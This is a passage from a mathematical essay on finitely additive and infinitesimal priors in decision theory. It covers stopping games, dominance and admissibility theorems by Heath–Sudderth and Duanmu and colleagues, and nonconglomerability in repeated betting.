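### Probabilities that add up only in finite sums

A *finitely additive* prior does assign probabilities to such events, with a total probability of 1. The probabilities of finitely many separate events must add up in the usual way, but those of infinitely many need not. For example, such a prior can give each integer probability 0 and the set of all integers probability 1.

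Under this prior, the probability that *k* is at most *n* is a finite sum of zeros, so every stop loses with probability 1 and passing is best. An ordinary lottery over stopping times does no better, because its chance of stopping at *k* or later tends to 0 as *k* grows. A less extreme prior also works. With *L* = 99 and *G* = 1, the prior can spread 99% of the probability over the integers in the ordinary way and the other 1% so thinly that no integer gets any of it. That 1% has the same effect as the state ∞, without changing the rules.

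Finitely additive priors do not help with the original counting game, because they still cannot give each of 101 numbers a probability of 1/100 or more.

In 1978, David Heath and William Sudderth proved a theorem that explains both results. If losses are bounded and the player can randomise, a strategy is extended admissible exactly when it maximises expected utility for some finitely additive prior. Passing is extended admissible in the stop-late-enough game but not in the original game, where a lottery over enough numbers beats it by a fixed amount in every state.

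In *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019) assume only that losses are bounded below, and allow infinite losses. Every decision problem then has a minimal complete class, and every undominated strategy maximises expected utility for some finitely additive prior. However, their players can also use finitely additive lotteries, and this changes which strategies are undominated.

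In the stopping game that pays 1 − 1/*n*, a lottery that gives every stopping time probability zero has an expected payoff of exactly 1, which no ordinary strategy reaches. In the stop-late-enough game, the same lottery stops later than any given *k* with probability one, so it wins in every state with probability one and dominates passing. The theorem therefore holds in this game because passing is now dominated, not because a prior supports passing.

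If the prior and the lottery both give every integer probability zero, the result depends on the order of averaging. For any fixed *k*, the lottery almost certainly picks a later stopping time and the player wins, but for any fixed stopping time, *k* is almost certainly larger and the player loses. This is Wald's game of naming the larger integer again. Schervish and colleagues note this and average over the lottery before the prior, which in effect lets the player choose second. No player could carry out such a lottery by flipping coins, because any procedure that is certain to end with a number gives the numbers probabilities that add up to 1.

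### Refusing a free gift

A dominated strategy can also maximise expected utility under a finitely additive prior. Suppose the hidden state is a positive integer *m*, and the player can accept a gift worth 1/*m*. Accepting is better than declining in every state. But if the prior gives each integer probability zero, then for any positive amount, the gift is worth less than that amount with probability one. Its expected value is therefore zero, and a player who maximises expected utility may decline it.

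Declining the gift is still extended admissible, because accepting it is not better by any fixed amount in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) explain in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* that Bruno de Finetti, who developed the theory of finitely additive probability, used a weak dominance principle for this reason. The principle rejects an option only if another beats it by a fixed amount in every state.

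Even this weak principle protects the player only when there are finitely many bets. Suppose each integer has a ticket that pays 1 if that integer is the hidden state. A player who gives every integer probability zero values each ticket at nothing, so giving one away seems fair. But if they give away every ticket, exactly one pays out, so they lose 1 whatever the hidden state is. An ordinary prior would prevent this, because its prices for the tickets would add up to 1. Finitely additive priors are therefore especially risky in endless games.

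Duanmu and colleagues prove a more exact result by adapting a condition that Stein introduced in 1955. It applies when players can randomise, each strategy's expected loss is bounded across the states, and the set of strategies is compact in some topology that makes the expected loss in each state vary continuously with the strategy. A strategy is then undominated exactly when, for every state *s* and every positive number ε, some finitely additive prior gives *s* a positive probability P(*s*) and puts the strategy's average loss within ε × P(*s*) of the lowest achievable.

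The gift problem shows why the test needs the factor P(*s*). In state 1 the gift is worth 1, so under any prior that gives this state probability *p*, declining falls short by at least *p*. The permitted shortfall is only ε*p*, so declining fails the test when ε is 1/2. In their introduction, Duanmu and colleagues summarise the theorem as saying that being undominated is equivalent to being Bayes under a finitely additive prior. That is too strong, because the gift problem meets both of the theorem's conditions, yet declining is Bayes under such a prior and still dominated.

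The stop-late-enough game does not meet the compactness condition, but passing still meets the test, because the prior can give *s* some probability and spread a total probability of at least *G*/(*G* + *L*) thinly over the other integers.

### Infinitesimal probabilities

Probabilities can instead be infinitesimal. Let *K* be an infinite integer, larger than every ordinary one, and suppose *k* is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to *K*. Each value has probability 1/(*K* + 1), and these add up to 1. The chance that *k* is at most an ordinary number *n* is (*n* + 1)/(*K* + 1), which is infinitesimal. Stopping at any ordinary-numbered turn therefore almost certainly loses, so passing is better.

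A player with this kind of prior also accepts the gift. If *m* is equally likely to be any integer from 1 to *K*, the gift's expected value is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*)/*K*, which is infinitesimal but positive.

The theorem of Duanmu and colleagues that supplied an infinitesimal prior for the safe option in a stopping game also covers infinitely many states. It assumes that the player can randomise, that losses are bounded below and that every strategy has a finite expected loss in every state, but not compactness or continuity. For any undominated strategy σ, some prior that is positive on every ordinary state makes σ at least as good as every ordinary strategy. The converse holds for the same reason as with ordinary priors that are positive on every state.

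The proof starts with finite lists of rival strategies and states. As in games with finitely many strategies, a finite set of states is enough to show that no lottery among the listed rivals dominates σ. Some ordinary prior that gives every listed state positive probability therefore makes σ at least as good as each of those rivals. When σ is passing, a longer list of stopping times requires the prior to put probability on higher integers, so no single ordinary prior works for every list.

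Nonstandard analysis, which Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s, supplies a single prior. It extends numbers, sets and functions so that every true statement in a certain formal language remains true of the extended objects, a property called the *transfer principle*. A set with *K* members is called *hyperfinite*, and by transfer it obeys every rule for finite sets that the language can express, even if *K* is infinite. Some hyperfinite list of states includes every ordinary state, and the same holds for strategies. Applying the result for finite lists to these two lists gives the prior.

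Rounding connects this prior to the other two repairs. Rounding each probability to the nearest ordinary number produces a finitely additive prior, and Duanmu and colleagues obtain the prior in their version of Stein's test this way. Duanmu and Roy round the states instead. In a compact set, every nonstandard state is infinitely close to an ordinary one, and by continuity, moving its probability to that ordinary state makes only an infinitesimal difference. Infinite integers round to ∞ if ∞ is among the states, and otherwise have no ordinary state to round to.

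The theorem allows nonstandard priors but compares σ only with ordinary strategies. Stopping at *K* would win for certain under the even prior from 0 to *K*, but *K* is infinite, so this is not an ordinary strategy. If such strategies were allowed, no other prior would make passing optimal. For every ordinary prior, some stopping number beats passing by more than *G*/2. By transfer, the same is true of every nonstandard prior, although the number may be infinite. Duanmu and Roy asked for an example of an undominated strategy that no nonstandard prior supports when rival strategies can also be nonstandard, and passing in this game is one.

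### Infinitesimal utilities for players who only rank outcomes

The players in *Let's look for coherence theorems* do not randomise, so the theorem does not apply to them. If they sort all the outcomes into finitely many ranks, we can still restore the link by making both their probabilities and utilities nonstandard.

The explicit construction for ranked outcomes needs an ε of at most one divided by the number of hidden states, so with ordinary numbers it works only for finitely many states. Nonstandard numbers extend it to infinitely many, using a hyperfinite set of *N* states that includes all the ordinary ones, with ε = 1/*N*. If σ is undominated, any ordinary strategy that never does worse than σ in an ordinary state must tie with it in all of them and, by transfer, in the nonstandard states too. Any other ordinary strategy does worse than σ in some ordinary state, and the construction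 makes that loss outweigh its gains in all the remaining states. So every undominated strategy maximises expected utility among ordinary strategies, however long the game.

For passing in the original counting game, this makes each integer from 0 to *K* equally likely and makes losing *K* + 1 times as bad as winning is good. This fits a player who dies if they lose, gets a cookie if they win, and refuses the bet at any ordinary odds. But such a player violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, since no lottery between winning and losing with ordinary odds is exactly as good as passing. That axiom is part of the standard case for maximising expected utility.

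### Are these priors beliefs?

One objection is that no agent could hold such beliefs or calculate with them. Duanmu and colleagues reply that their result does not use a "weakened notion of prior". They have enlarged the number system, and the new priors obey the same laws in the larger system as ordinary priors do in the old one. Duanmu and Roy similarly describe these priors as extreme statements of uncertainty.

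This is a good answer to the objection that the priors are not really probabilities, and a partial answer to the worry about calculation. An agent can treat *K* as a symbol, as in the calculations for the stop-late-enough game, and can use Bayes' rule, since the infinitesimal factors cancel as they did in Hammond's example. With a finitely additive prior that gives every integer probability zero, an agent who learned that *k* is at most 10 would have to divide zero by zero. But the general theorem proves only that a suitable prior exists, without giving a way to find one.

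Another objection is that we learn very little from the link if priors can be this flexible. For players who can randomise, maximising expected utility in this sense is the same condition as being undominated, so we can't infer anything more from it about how an agent will behave. That seems right, and it limits how far the result can support the coherence argument. The equivalence is still useful to statisticians, because finding a prior can be easier than comparing a procedure with every rival. Duanmu and colleagues prove that, for any undominated procedure, one can in principle use a nonstandard version of Blyth's method to show that it is undominated. They apply the method to the Graybill–Deal estimator, which estimates the common mean of two normal populations and gives more weight to the sample that varies less. They show that no estimator in a certain class of unbiased estimators dominates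 it.

The most serious problem for games of many turns arises when the player can reconsider. Suppose there are two hidden integers, *j* and *k*, and the player thinks each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *K*, independently of the other. A ticket pays 1 if *k* is larger than *j*. It is worth almost exactly 0.50, so the player agrees to sell one for 0.60. The host then reveals *j*. Whatever ordinary integer it is, *k* is almost certainly larger, so the player is willing to buy an identical ticket for 0.90. The payouts of the two tickets cancel out, and the player has lost 0.30 in every ordinary state. Refusing both trades dominates making them.

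Statisticians call this kind of conflict *nonconglomerability*. The player's initial probability lies outside the range of the probabilities they could have after any ordinary observation. Duanmu and Roy describe this as a drawback of leaving the standard Bayesian framework, and aim to avoid it by using infinitesimals. They succeed in the extended model, because *j* is almost certainly infinite and the probabilities after each possible value of *j* average to the initial probability. But the host can only reveal an ordinary integer, so the conflict remains for the player.

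At the start, the player would reject the plan of selling and then buying back whatever *j* turns out to be, because it is worth −0.30, which is worse than not trading at all. Buying back only if *j* is at most 10 is slightly better than never buying back, and a limit of 100 is better still. As with Eve's apple, a player who cannot commit to a plan can follow Bayes' rule at every step and still end up with a dominated strategy.
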